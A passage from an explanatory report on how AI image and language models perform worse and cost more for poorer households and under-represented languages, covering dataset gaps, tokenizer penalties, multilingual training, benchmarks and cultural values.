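A low score is not necessarily a mistake, since the model may still rank "light source" above every other label. But low scores can still do damage, because developers use CLIP scores to choose which web pictures to train on. Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 5 billion English-captioned pictures that CLIP rated as good matches. Compared with a model trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size, the resulting model did better on standard tests, which lean towards Western content, but worse on tests of cultural diversity. A model that performs poorly on pictures from poorer homes can thus help to remove such pictures from the next model's training data.

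A second collection, GeoDE, has about 61,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object, with roughly equal numbers from six world regions. Richards and colleagues found that ResNets, an older type of model, were on average 14.5 percentage points more accurate on European than on African photographs in Dollar Street, but only 5.0 points more accurate in GeoDE.

GeoDE's short list of objects probably explains part of this. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) identifies 100 objects that appear only rarely in Dollar Street photographs, such as calabashes and earthen pots. None matched any of GeoDE's 40 labels, and only eight matched one of ImageNet's 1,000. A test that leaves out the objects that differ most between places is likely to understate the gap. Dollar Street does include these objects, but usually under a different label.

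### Three causes that need different cures

A high error rate for a group has at least three possible causes, which often occur together, so the rate alone does not identify what went wrong. A developer who mistakes one cause for another may spend a lot of money on data that does not help.

The simplest cause is a shortage of examples. The group's pictures resemble those the developer already has, but the model was trained on too few of them to learn the details that differ. More examples of the same kind will reduce the error, as in the table above, and reweighting the existing ones may help in the meantime.

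Another cause is that the same thing can look different in different places. A model trained mostly on bridegrooms in black suits may not recognise an Indian bridegroom in an embroidered coat. Shankar and colleagues' software labelled Indian bridegrooms "chain mail", "academic gown" and "vestment". These labels all describe clothing, but when the researchers mapped which parts of several misclassified pictures had influenced the software most, they found the men's faces. They did not explain this, but it suggests that adding pictures of wedding clothes may not be enough to solve the problem.

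When a model makes errors because things look different from its training examples, which examples developers add matters more than how many. Ten thousand photographs from well-off flats in Nairobi would improve Kenya's representation ratio but might not help a model recognise a village kitchen. Developers need pictures that show the range of ways people cook, wash and sleep, including in low-income homes.

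The third cause is that a label means something different locally or does not fit at all. Dollar Street files clay pots and cool boxes under "refrigerator" because some households use them to keep food cool. One photograph from Malawi labelled "toothpaste" shows charcoal, which people there also use to clean their teeth. Software that calls the object charcoal is right, but the test counts its answer as wrong. Nwatu and colleagues estimate that, for the average label, about 38% of the photographs show something other than what the label names. They used a language model to find these mismatches, so the figure is approximate, but it is high enough to suggest that some of the reported income gap comes from the test rather than the software.

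Adding more photographs would not fix this, because they would have the same unsuitable labels. Nwatu and colleagues instead described each object by its use. They described a bed as an object that provides a place to sleep, which covers a Western bed, a Nepali charpai and a Malawian straw mat. They then used CLIP to search for the photographs that fit each description and measured what share it found.

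The new descriptions shrank the difference between richer and poorer households by a median of 6 percentage points with CLIP and 11 with SigLIP 2, a newer Google model of the same type. But CLIP also found fewer of the right photographs overall. Given a description of an object that cleans dishes, it returned pictures of dishes. Descriptions that combined the name and the use worked better for poorer households and slightly worse for richer ones. Changing the label can therefore reduce the gap without new training data, though partly by making the model worse for everyone.

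These causes correspond loosely to the parts of Rolf and colleagues' formula. A shortage of examples means a small n_g. Differences in appearance make data from elsewhere less useful, so the group's error rate depends almost entirely on its own examples. Labels that do not fit raise the error floor.

### Whether better models close the gap

Richards and colleagues at Meta tested whether image models that improve in general also improve for everyone, as many developers assume. They compared the accuracy of 98 models on ImageNet, the standard test, with their accuracy on Dollar Street photographs from each region.

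Better ImageNet models also did better on Dollar Street, but they improved much less there than on three other tests of how well ImageNet models handle unfamiliar pictures. Between the weakest and strongest models, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on Dollar Street and by an average of 63 on the other three. On Dollar Street, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for pictures from Europe as for those from Africa, so the gap between the two more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest.

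That tripling overstates the change, because very weak models always have small gaps. A model that recognises only 10% of European photographs cannot be more than 10 points worse on African ones. From a more reasonable starting point, the gap grew modestly, from 14.5 points for the average ResNet to 17.0 for the best CLIP model. Accuracy on African photographs also rose, though by less than on European ones, so people in Africa are still better off with the newer model.

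Still, the finding contradicts the idea that general progress will close the gap on its own. On GeoDE, by contrast, Richards and colleagues found that accuracy rose at similar rates across regions and that a model's score on standard tests did not predict its regional gap.

They also tried several common techniques for making models more robust, such as training on blurred or blended pictures. Most made the gap slightly smaller on one collection and larger on the other. The best of them, AugMix, reduced the gap from 15.2 to 14.2 points on Dollar Street and from 5.0 to 3.1 on GeoDE. These techniques only alter existing pictures, so a model trained on altered photographs of American stoves still doesn't see stoves from other countries.

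Training on pictures from the right places helped far more. The researchers took a model trained on ImageNet and used Dollar Street photographs to retrain only its last layer, the part that turns what the model has detected into a label. Its accuracy on other Dollar Street photographs rose from 23% to 77%, and the regional gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Some of this improvement must come from learning how Dollar Street uses its labels, which would not help elsewhere. But the model's accuracy also rose on GeoDE, which it had not trained on, from 65% to 77%, and the gap there fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points.

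The last layer can only work with what the earlier layers detect, so its success suggests that the original model already detected much of what it needed in the African photographs but had learned to attach the wrong names. This is encouraging for adaptation, at least for objects like these.

### Newer models

Newer models have narrowed the gap, but slowly. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces an image model from Meta and compares its accuracy across household incomes with that of two predecessors. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies.

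| Model | Accuracy, low income | Accuracy, high income | Gap in points | Low-income error ÷ high-income error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 (2022) | 59.7% | 86.6% | 26.9 | 3.0 |
| DINOv2 (2023) | 67.4% | 90.5% | 23.1 | 3.4 |
| DINOv3 (2025) | 69.6% | 90.9% | 21.3 | 3.3 |

Whether this counts as progress towards equality depends on the measure. The gap in error rates between low-income and high-income households fell by about a fifth in percentage points. But the low-income error rate was about three times the high-income rate with the oldest model, and the ratio is slightly higher with the newest, because errors fell by a quarter for the poorest group and by a third for the richest. The gap between Europe and Africa also narrowed, from 19.7 to 14.0 points, but models still make about two and a half times as many errors on photographs from Africa as on those from Europe.

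A percentage-point gap tends to shrink once the better-off group approaches 100%, because that group has little left to gain. This is probably one reason studies disagree about whether progress widens or narrows the gap. Richards and colleagues included many weak models, for which the gap had room to grow, whereas all three models in the table already scored at least 87% for high-income households. Reporting each group's error rate alongside the gap would avoid much of this confusion.

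Wang and colleagues at Google tested more directly whether a larger collection would solve the problem. They trained models of three sizes on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion different pictures. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so those with smaller collections repeated their pictures. They conclude that the largest collection reduced disparities, but their figures for Dollar Street hardly support this. The gap between income groups fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points for the smallest model, rose slightly from 29.7 to 30.4 for the middle one, and stayed at about 32 for the largest. The gap shrank for all three sizes only on GeoDE, where it was below 5 points to begin with.

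This result is surprisingly strong because the smaller collections were random samples of the largest, so pictures from poorer homes should have become about a hundred times as numerous too. If a shortage of examples were the main cause of the Dollar Street gap, that increase should have reduced it noticeably. Labels that do not fit are a more likely explanation for at least part of the gap, although the models were also fairly small and may have had little capacity for rare objects. The larger collection did help the largest model guess where a Dollar Street photograph came from. Its error fell from 65% to 54%, so the extra pictures evidently contained information about more places.

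*SigLIP 2* (2025) reports a similarly small change. Between two models of the same size, accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 50.3% with SigLIP to 54.2% with SigLIP 2, and the income gap shrank "slightly". Both models scored about 93% on GeoDE.

These models convert pictures into a form that other software can use. The results may not carry over to the newest frontier models, which are much larger and can often work out what an unfamiliar object is for from the rest of the picture. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of general-purpose models, suggests that income differences persist but can be small. Its written questions require reasoning about places and their locations. All four models tested did better on questions about richer places, by 1.1 to 3.1 points in a set of 41,540 questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap. Answering such questions is a different skill from recognising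 a stove, so this doesn't show that the gap in image recognition has closed.

The same test shows that small samples can mislead. In a smaller set of 4,979 questions, every model also appeared to do worse on sparsely populated areas, by as much as 5.6 points. In the larger set, this difference almost vanished for three of the models, including Gemini, because the smaller set had a different mix of places. The income gap appeared in both sets.

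Large differences in accuracy can also persist in software used for practical work. *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (2026) evaluates four datasets that estimate building area around the world. It reports R², which is 1 when the estimates match the true figures perfectly and about 0 when they are no better than assuming the average everywhere. One product, TEMPO, scored 0.87 in high-income regions and between 0.77 and 0.79 in all others. Another, GHSL, scored 0.49 in high-income regions, 0.64 in upper-middle-income ones and 0.02 in lower-middle-income ones. GHSL's estimate of total building area in lower-middle-income regions was about twice the true figure, while TEMPO's was 19% too high. A planner in a lower-middle-income country would therefore benefit far more from choosing the right product than from waiting for the average product to improve.

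## Why language models do worse and cost more in under-represented languages

Language models, like image software, make more mistakes when their training data contains few relevant examples. People who use under-represented languages can also pay more for the same service. Companies charge developers by the token, a unit of text that suits English. On GPT-5, a question in Odia, which more than 35 million Indians speak, takes about five times as many tokens as the same question in English.

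### How a model reads text

A *tokenizer* is a program that cuts text into tokens, the units a language model works with. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single byte, the small unit in which computers store text. Developers usually build the list of tokens with byte-pair encoding. They start with single bytes, find the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text and add it to the list as a new token, then repeat this many thousands of times. GPT-4's list has about 100,000 tokens and GPT-5's about 200,000.

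Common English words get their own tokens because the sample of text used to build the tokenizer contains so much English. Words that are rare in the sample remain split into several tokens. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer splits the French *voudrais* ("would like") into "v", "oud" and "rais". It may split text in a script that hardly appears in the sample into single bytes, and a letter of the Hindi script takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter.

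The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) gives token counts for one sentence in seven languages, including these three:

| Sentence | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please. | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 我想买一张去东京的火车票。 (Chinese) | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| أريد أن أشتري تذكرة قطار إلى طوكيو لو سمحت. (Arabic) | 34 | 19 | 32 |

Chinese text costs about the same to process as English despite its very different script, probably because tokenizer developers had plenty of Chinese text. Arabic costs about two and a half times as much as English on two of the models and one and a half times as much on GPT-5.

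GPT-5 uses a tokenizer from 2024 that greatly reduced the number of tokens needed for some languages. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that a short greeting fell from 145 tokens to 33 in Gujarati and from 159 to 45 in Telugu, while the English version fell from 27 to 24. One greeting is a small sample, though, and short everyday sentences can make a tokenizer look more efficient than it is.

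Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, used a much larger sample of 2,009 professionally translated sentences in 25 combinations of Indian language and script. They divided the number of tokens in each language by the number in English for the same sentences. A ratio of 2 means the language takes twice as many tokens as English. Two of the tokenizers below come from Sarvam AI, an Indian company.

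| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Bengali | 5.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Urdu | 4.4 | 1.7 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Mizo | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Odia | 12.5 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Santali | 12.8 | 13.7 | 11.8 | 1.8 |

OpenAI's newer tokenizer greatly reduced the token penalty for Hindi and Bengali but slightly increased it for Santali, which has about seven million speakers and its own script, Ol Chiki. Sarvam-30B shows that such a penalty is avoidable, but local design doesn't guarantee that a tokenizer will avoid it. Sarvam's earlier tokenizer, Sarvam-1, was among the best for Hindi but the worst tested for Urdu, another major Indian language, which uses Arabic script. Script is only part of the explanation, since Mizo uses the Latin alphabet and still needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as English on the best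 tokenizers.

How people type also affects the number of tokens. Many Indians write Hindi in Latin letters and mix it with English. GPT-4o's tokenizer needed only 1.28 times as many tokens for social media posts written this way as for their English translations. With GPT-4's older tokenizer, switching from a native script to Latin letters cut the number of tokens by about half to three-quarters, so people could avoid many of the extra tokens by giving up their own script.

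African languages show a similar pattern. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared 11 tokenizers on 20 languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the ratio was 1.35 for Hausa, 1.85 for Yoruba and 7.36 for Amharic. Google's Gemma 4, which has an unusually long list of 262,000 tokens, cut the Amharic ratio to 2.47. But a longer list doesn't help unless the developers include the language's script in the sample from which they build the list. For N'Ko, a West African script, Gemma 4 had a ratio of 8.73, while Qwen 3, a Chinese model with a list of about 152,000 tokens, had a ratio of 5.96.

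These African ratios are probably too high for some languages, because Somide counts tokens per word rather than per sentence. In Zulu, as in Turkish, one word often expresses what takes several words in English. If a Zulu sentence has six words where the English one has ten, Somide's Zulu ratio of 2.26 corresponds to only about 1.4 for the whole sentence. This also affects Amharic to some extent, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

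Some European languages also need more tokens than English. Greek and Maltese take about 3.1 tokens per word, compared with 1.2 for English, according to Somide's summary of *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026).

### What extra tokens cost

If a language needs r times as many tokens as English for the same content, three costs follow directly:

price = r × the English price
time to write an answer = r × the English time
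text that fits in the model = 1/r of the English amount

Users pay more because companies charge per token, and they wait longer because a model normally writes its answer one token at a time. They can also fit less text in the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. Marathi has a ratio of 1.82 on GPT-5, so a Marathi user pays 82% more, waits 82% longer for the full answer and can fit in 55% as much text. An Odia user can fit in 20% as much.

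The limit on how much text a model can process at once matters most for services that give the model documents to consult, as ASHABot does with its health handbooks. By Somide's figures, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English with GPT-5's tokenizer but only about 14,000 words of Amharic. With Gemma 4's tokenizer, the same window would hold about 42,000 words of Amharic.

Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly cost of a customer-service chatbot handling 100,000 conversations, each with 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens when written in English. At GPT-4o's list price, it would cost about $600 in English, $1,090 in Marathi and $3,000 in Odia. These estimates assume that the whole conversation is in the customer's language. Developers often put the same long instructions in English before each conversation, which would narrow the difference.

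A developer's choice of model can affect the price more than the language does. The same Odia service would cost about $54 on Sarvam's largest model, less than a tenth of the price of the English service on GPT-4o. That comparison does not account for the quality of the answers, which the researchers did not measure.

Models that reason at length before answering reduce the tokenizer penalty in another way. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found that the models they tested reasoned almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question, so the penalty applies to the answer but not to the reasoning. However, the reasoning tends to be somewhat longer when the question is not in English. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) report that Google's Gemini models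 reasoned longer in other languages than in English, by about 5% on maths questions and 15–20% on most other tests.

Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens to reason and 200 to answer in English. In Odia, it might use 1,200 to reason and 1,000 to answer. The Odia total is about 1.8 times the English total, far less than the fivefold difference for the answer alone.

Developers who run a free model on their own machines avoid per-token charges but still need the extra computing. Some of these models also have less suitable tokenizers. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports a ratio for Bengali of 1.56 on GPT-4o and about 4.5 on two open models, Qwen2.5 and a Mistral model. A clinic that runs a model offline because its internet connection is unreliable may therefore get slower answers and fit less text into the model at once.

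Training also costs more. *The Token Tax* (2025) estimates that a language needing twice as many tokens costs four times as much to train on. That is probably too high, and twice the cost is a better rough guess, because the estimate assumes that all the computing grows with the square of the text's length, when only part of it does.

The ratio of another language's token count to English's can fall without saving anyone money. When Anthropic changed its tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the blog post *opus 4.7* (2026) counted 31% more tokens for English prose and no change for Hindi or Arabic, so Hindi moved closer to English only because English became more expensive.

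### Cost and accuracy are separate problems

In Somide's comparison of 15 languages, those with higher token costs did not tend to have lower accuracy. The correlation between a language's token-cost ratio and GPT-4o's average accuracy on three tasks from AfroBench, a collection of tests in African languages, was almost zero (0.04).

| Language | Token ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.54 | 74.4% |
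| Wolof | 1.52 | 37.0% |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 59.3% |

Swahili and Wolof have nearly the same ratio, but accuracy is twice as high in Swahili. Somide attributes such differences to the amount of text available for training, which is plausible, though he did not measure it. Fifteen languages are too few to rule out some effect of the tokenizer on accuracy. Still, the comparison suggests that a better tokenizer would make models cheaper to use in Wolof without improving the answers much, and that better answers would require more training in Wolof.

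### Training more on the smaller languages

A developer who picks training documents at random will train a model mostly on English. To give smaller languages a larger share, many developers use a *sampling temperature*, T:

p_i = n_i^(1/T) / Σ_j n_j^(1/T)

Here n_i is the number of documents in language i, and p_i is that language's share of training. The denominator sums over all languages. At T = 1, each language's share of training equals its share of the documents. As T rises, the shares become more equal.

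Suppose one language has 1,000,000 documents and another has 1,000. At T = 1, the smaller language gets 1,000 / 1,001,000, or 0.1% of training. At T = 3, the formula uses cube roots, which are 100 and 10, so the smaller language gets 10/110, or 9.1%. It still has only 1,000 documents, so in a training run of 1,001,000 documents, the model trains on each of them about 91 times instead of once.

Repeated documents are worth less each time. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a separate project from the count of datasets described earlier, express this with a formula for training that goes through the same text more than once:

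effective data = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

U is the amount of distinct text, D is the total amount of text used in training, including repeats, and λ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The result cannot exceed U × (1 + 1/λ), however often a developer repeats the text. The last column below uses an invented λ of 0.1, which sets the limit at 11 times U.

| Temperature | Small language's share | Passes over each document | Equivalent in new documents |
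|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 31 | 10,500 |
| 3 | 9.1% | 91 | 11,000 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 500 | 11,000 |

Raising T from 1 to 2 helps the small language a great deal in this example. Raising it from 2 to 3 triples the small language's share again but adds almost no further benefit, and it takes training time away from the larger language. Even at best, the 1,000 documents are worth about 1% of the larger collection.

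Longpre and colleagues saw the same flattening in practice with Hindi and Swahili, which had less than 0.3% as much text as English in the web collection they used. After many passes over that text, further training brought smaller and smaller gains. A higher temperature, like reweighting, therefore helps most when a language already has a fair amount of text.

### What languages gain and lose by sharing a model

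A model can apply what it learns in one language to another, which researchers call *cross-lingual transfer*. For example, it may learn arithmetic mostly from English text and then do sums in Swahili. But the languages also share a limited number of parameters, so learning one can leave less capacity for the others. *ATLAS* is the largest public attempt to measure both effects, with 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters.

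To measure transfer, the researchers trained a model on a single language for 42 billion tokens and recorded how well it predicted new text. They then trained a second model half on that language and half on another, and counted how many tokens it needed to do equally well:

transfer score = (2 × 42 billion − tokens needed) / 42 billion

If the second model needs 84 billion tokens, it has trained on the first language for 42 billion, as much as before. The other language neither helped nor hurt, so the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if the model needs only 63 billion tokens, and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

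The result is a matrix of 38 by 38 languages, or 1,444 pairs. The team measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results, so individual entries may be inaccurate. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main version of the matrix. Pairs that shared a script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that did not. Both averages are negative, which means that languages hindered each other on average, though less when they shared a script.

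Help was often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not meaningfully correlate with how much it gained in return. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language, so the languages with the least text may gain least from sharing a model. However, the experiment split training equally between the two languages in each pair, whereas Pashto would have a tiny share of a real mixture.

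The cost of adding languages has the unhelpful name "curse of multilinguality". Longpre and colleagues describe it with this formula:

prediction error ≈ E + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text per language. The other letters are constants, and E is the error floor. The exponent 0.11 is positive, so adding languages raises the error unless the model also grows. The exponent −0.04 is slightly negative, so the model needs a little less text per language when it is trained on more languages.

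To serve four times as many languages equally well, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. The computing required grows roughly in proportion to model size multiplied by total text, so it increases about 3.8 times. This is a moderate expense for a large company, which suggests that frontier models could cover far more languages without getting worse at English.

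The estimate assumes that every language supplies the same amount of text and that developers never have to train on the same text twice. Most of the languages still to be added could not meet either condition. Their main obstacle is a shortage of text, which a larger model does not fix. For most of these languages, the shortage also makes it sensible for developers to start from an existing multilingual model. In the experiments, training a model from scratch on one language overtook this approach only after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

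### Translated tests and local tests

The simplest way to measure these differences is to translate an English test into other languages. MGSM has 250 school maths problems in English and ten other languages, and Global-MMLU translates general-knowledge questions from an English test. Because the questions are the same in every language, a lower score in Bengali should reflect the model's weaker ability in Bengali rather than harder questions.

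Translation errors can distort comparisons of a model's scores across languages. MGSM had enough of them that researchers released a corrected version in 2025. A translated test also covers only the topics chosen for the original, so a model could get a perfect score on American exam questions translated into Telugu without knowing anything about Telangana.

INCLUDE instead uses questions that people wrote in each language, many of them about regional matters. This comes closer to what local users might ask, but it makes scores harder to compare across languages. If the German questions are about driving licences and the French ones are about something else, a difference in score may come from the topics rather than the language. Local tests are therefore better suited to comparing models within one language.

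Skorobogat and colleagues argue that neither kind of test measures language skill very well. Across six versions of leading open models, scores on a translated maths competition closely followed scores on an English one (correlation 0.94), and scores on INCLUDE followed those on an English knowledge test (0.83). Most of the mistakes they examined from one model were errors of reasoning or fact. In Bengali, over 96% of the mistakes on INCLUDE came from not knowing the answer, and very few from misunderstanding the question.

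One proposed test is to translate a passage from English into another language and back, then check what has changed. Models' scores on this test had a correlation of 0.94 with users' ratings, but the ratings cover only seven well-documented languages and a small sample of six model versions. The differences were much larger in under-represented languages, where the open models scored below 50 out of 100, compared with above 88 in well-documented languages. A score under 80 means that a person should review the translation.

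This argument matters less to someone who needs an answer than to someone studying language skill. A model that understands a question perfectly but lacks the fact to answer it doesn't help a farmer in West Bengal. Tests such as INCLUDE measure that failure, even when the cause is missing knowledge rather than poor Bengali.

Most languages have neither kind of test. According to *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026), broad tests that do not rely on machine translation exist for fewer than 30 languages.

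### Recent scores

The best models of 2026 can translate into many languages that earlier ones could barely handle, though quality still varies widely. *M-GATE*, a test from August 2026, reports normalised translation scores on difficult texts. Higher scores are better, and GPT-5, from 2025, is included for comparison.

| Language | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
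| Maltese | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Assamese | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Tigrinya | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Fijian | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Quechua | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, scores rose considerably in Tigrinya, Fijian and Quechua but not in Kinyarwanda. The number of speakers is evidently a poor guide to how well a model handles a language. Scores are highest in Maltese, which has only about half a million speakers, far fewer than Quechua or Kinyarwanda. The European Union publishes its laws in Maltese, one of its official languages, so developers have a large supply of professional translations. Newer models have come out since August and may do better.

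For Southeast Asia, *DeepSEA* (October 2026) reports that the score of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on one task fell from 87.9 in English to 81.7 in under-represented languages. The difference almost disappeared when the task was to summarise an article. The best models also translated well, with an error score (lower is better) of 2.4 for well-documented languages and 3.5 for under-represented ones. Among models that anyone can download, Gemma 3's error score rose from 2.9 to 6.1, and the small Llama 3.1 model scored 14.8 in the under-represented languages. An organisation that can afford only a small model will therefore see a much larger gap than it would with a frontier model.

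Longer tasks leave more room for mistakes. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out a series of steps for the user, in English and ten other languages. Each agent had three attempts at a task. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on about 74% of tasks in the other languages, 9.1 percentage points lower than in English. The gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 8.8 points. Flaws in the translated tasks may explain some of these gaps.

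### Speech

A language that a model handles well in writing may still have no usable speech recognition. Speech software generally needs recordings, usually with accurate transcripts, and a language can have thousands of web pages but hardly any transcribed speech. People who cannot read, or who never learned to write their first language, depend on speech the most.

The usual measure is the *word error rate*:

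word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If the software gets one word of a ten-word question wrong and drops another, the word error rate is 20%. Even at a 10% rate, a ten-word question has only about a 35% chance of being transcribed without error if errors fall at random (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Many errors are harmless, but one in the name of a medicine may not be. Word error rates are also hard to compare between languages, because in a language with long words, such as Zulu, one wrong ending makes the whole word count as wrong.

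Many voice services chain several models together. OpenAI's first voice mode for ChatGPT used one model to turn speech into text, another to write an answer and a third to read it aloud. Even a better language model can only guess at words that the speech-to-text model missed. GPT-4o replaced the chain with a single model that takes in sound directly. When it launched in 2024, Notebookcheck noted that it still did poorly at recognising speech in African and Southeast Asian languages. Newer speech models may do better, but a written test in a language such as Yoruba can't show whether they do.

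### How much of the gap remains

There is strong evidence that general progress in language models helps speakers of under-represented languages. A 2023-era version of ChatGPT scored zero in a test of translation involving Zulu, according to Chatham House. On school science questions that OpenAI used in 2024, accuracy rose from 6% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71% with GPT-4o in Amharic, and from 27% to 66% in Yoruba. English accuracy rose from 80% to 95%, so the gap between English and Amharic shrank from 74 percentage points to 23. The ratio of the error rates did not improve, as with the household photographs. GPT-4o made more than five times as many mistakes in Amharic as in English, roughly the same ratio as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

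Bajpai and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay looked for the same trend in 20 models released between 2024 and 2026. To separate better transfer between languages from better general performance, they compared how often a model answered each question correctly in its original language and in other languages. A score of 0.9 means that if a model always answers a question correctly in the original language, it answers correctly about 90% of the time in the others.

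The median score rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones on the corrected school maths test, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on a test of reasoning and general knowledge in 29 languages. The researchers call both tests nearly solved in this respect. Some newer models' training data may have included the questions, which would exaggerate the progress but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The pattern was different for facts. A third test, ECLeKTic, takes facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language and checks whether models can answer questions about them in eleven others. Results on this test showed no clear improvement over time. Transfer was also weaker between languages with different scripts (0.62, compared with 0.79 for languages that share a script), although script made little difference in the other two tests. Models evidently transfer reasoning methods between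 languages more easily than facts.

Bajpai and colleagues consider this less important in practice because models can now search the web. That is a fair point about facts on Wikipedia, but search cannot find local knowledge that nobody has put online, such as which clinic has a vaccine in stock or what farmers in one district call a pest. A larger model or better transfer will not supply it either.

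Dialects are harder to judge because researchers rarely test them. The Arabic sentence about the train ticket, for example, is in Modern Standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and formal speech, which few people would use at a ticket office. Tests that use only the standard language can show a gap closing for Arabic without measuring whether it is closing for Moroccan or Sudanese speakers.

The two positions are therefore largely compatible. The gap is closing quickly for reasoning and translation in languages with a fair amount of text, at least for people who can use the best models. It remains large for languages such as Quechua and for small models, and progress on recalling facts across languages has stalled. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that safeguards against harmful answers also tend to be less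 reliable outside the dominant languages. Thousands of languages have no test, so nobody can say whether the gap is closing for them.

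## Whose concepts and values language models reproduce

A language model can write correct Hindi and still fill it with American examples. One model used a Caesar salad as an example in a lesson for a rural Indian school, where few pupils are likely to have eaten one. Translating the lesson into Hindi would not have made the salad more familiar.

Some local concepts have no close Western equivalent. A model trained mainly on Western text may, for example, translate the word "caste" correctly but miss what it implies about a marriage or a job. Many Indigenous traditions are missing from models because people pass them on by word of mouth rather than in writing, according to Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin researcher in Canada, told Axios that communities also keep some knowledge private on purpose. Natale, Biggio and Arora (2025) note in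 *Global AI cultures* that many Indigenous communities in Latin America and the Pacific may not want AI companies to train on their data. Developers should therefore not assume that they are entitled to collect every concept their models lack.

### Three ways to miss a concept

Mihalcea and colleagues point out that a model may lack cultural knowledge, fail to apply it at the right moment, or describe a culture only as an outsider would. These failures can look alike to a user but need different remedies.

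An early 2024 article in The Conversation gives an example of a language model lacking cultural knowledge. The model's output described a person eating a "dutch baby", a kind of pancake, as "disgusting and mean". After researchers trained the model on a collection of facts about traditions and concepts from many cultures, its answer changed to the person feeling "full and satisfied".

The same article shows how a model can have the relevant information and not use it. In 2023, ChatGPT suggested that a couple who tipped 4% in a Madrid restaurant were frugal or unhappy with the service, although tipping is optional in Spain. By early 2024 it could explain national differences when asked whether a tip was appropriate. But it still assumed that guests who arrived for dinner at 8:30 p.m. were late, without being told when their hosts expected them. Newer models may well handle these particular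 cases, but a model can make the same kind of mistake whenever a user doesn't mention the country.

To illustrate the outsider's view, Mihalcea and colleagues describe an 11-year-old Romanian boy who asks an AI system for male role models. It suggests Nicolae Ceaușescu, the former dictator, because he "played a significant role in the Romanian history". That is true and might appear in a foreign encyclopedia, but few Romanians would recommend him to a child. Similarly, Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University told Axios that models often describe all Indian food as "rich and aromatic and spicy", although some of it isn't.

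More facts were enough to correct the mistake about the pancake, and mentioning Spain might have corrected the one about the tip. An outsider's view is harder to correct, because more text about Romania won't help much if foreigners wrote it.

### Comparing a model's values with a country's

Values are harder to check than facts about food or tipping because there is no correct answer, so researchers compare a model's answers with people's. Most use the World Values Survey, which has asked representative samples of people in about 120 countries and territories about religion, family, politics and trust. Researchers ask a model the same questions and either repeat each one many times or read off the probability the model gives each option.

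Suppose a question has two options. The model chooses the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. In country A, people split 75/25, and in country B they split 30/70. A simple measure of the gap is half the sum of the differences:

gap with A = (|80 − 75| + |20 − 25|) / 2 = 5 points
gap with B = (|80 − 30| + |20 − 70|) / 2 = 50 points

Averaging such gaps over many questions shows which countries' answers the model's resemble most.

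A smaller gap doesn't always mean better representation. A model that always chose the second option would be only 30 points from country B, down from 50, but it would never give the answer that 30% of people there prefer. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) raises this problem about the whole field, because the usual tests measure only group averages and a model could score well by treating everyone in a country as the same typical person.

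### Early comparisons

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. They put the questions to one of the company's models, which had learned mostly from English text and from ratings by North Americans. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

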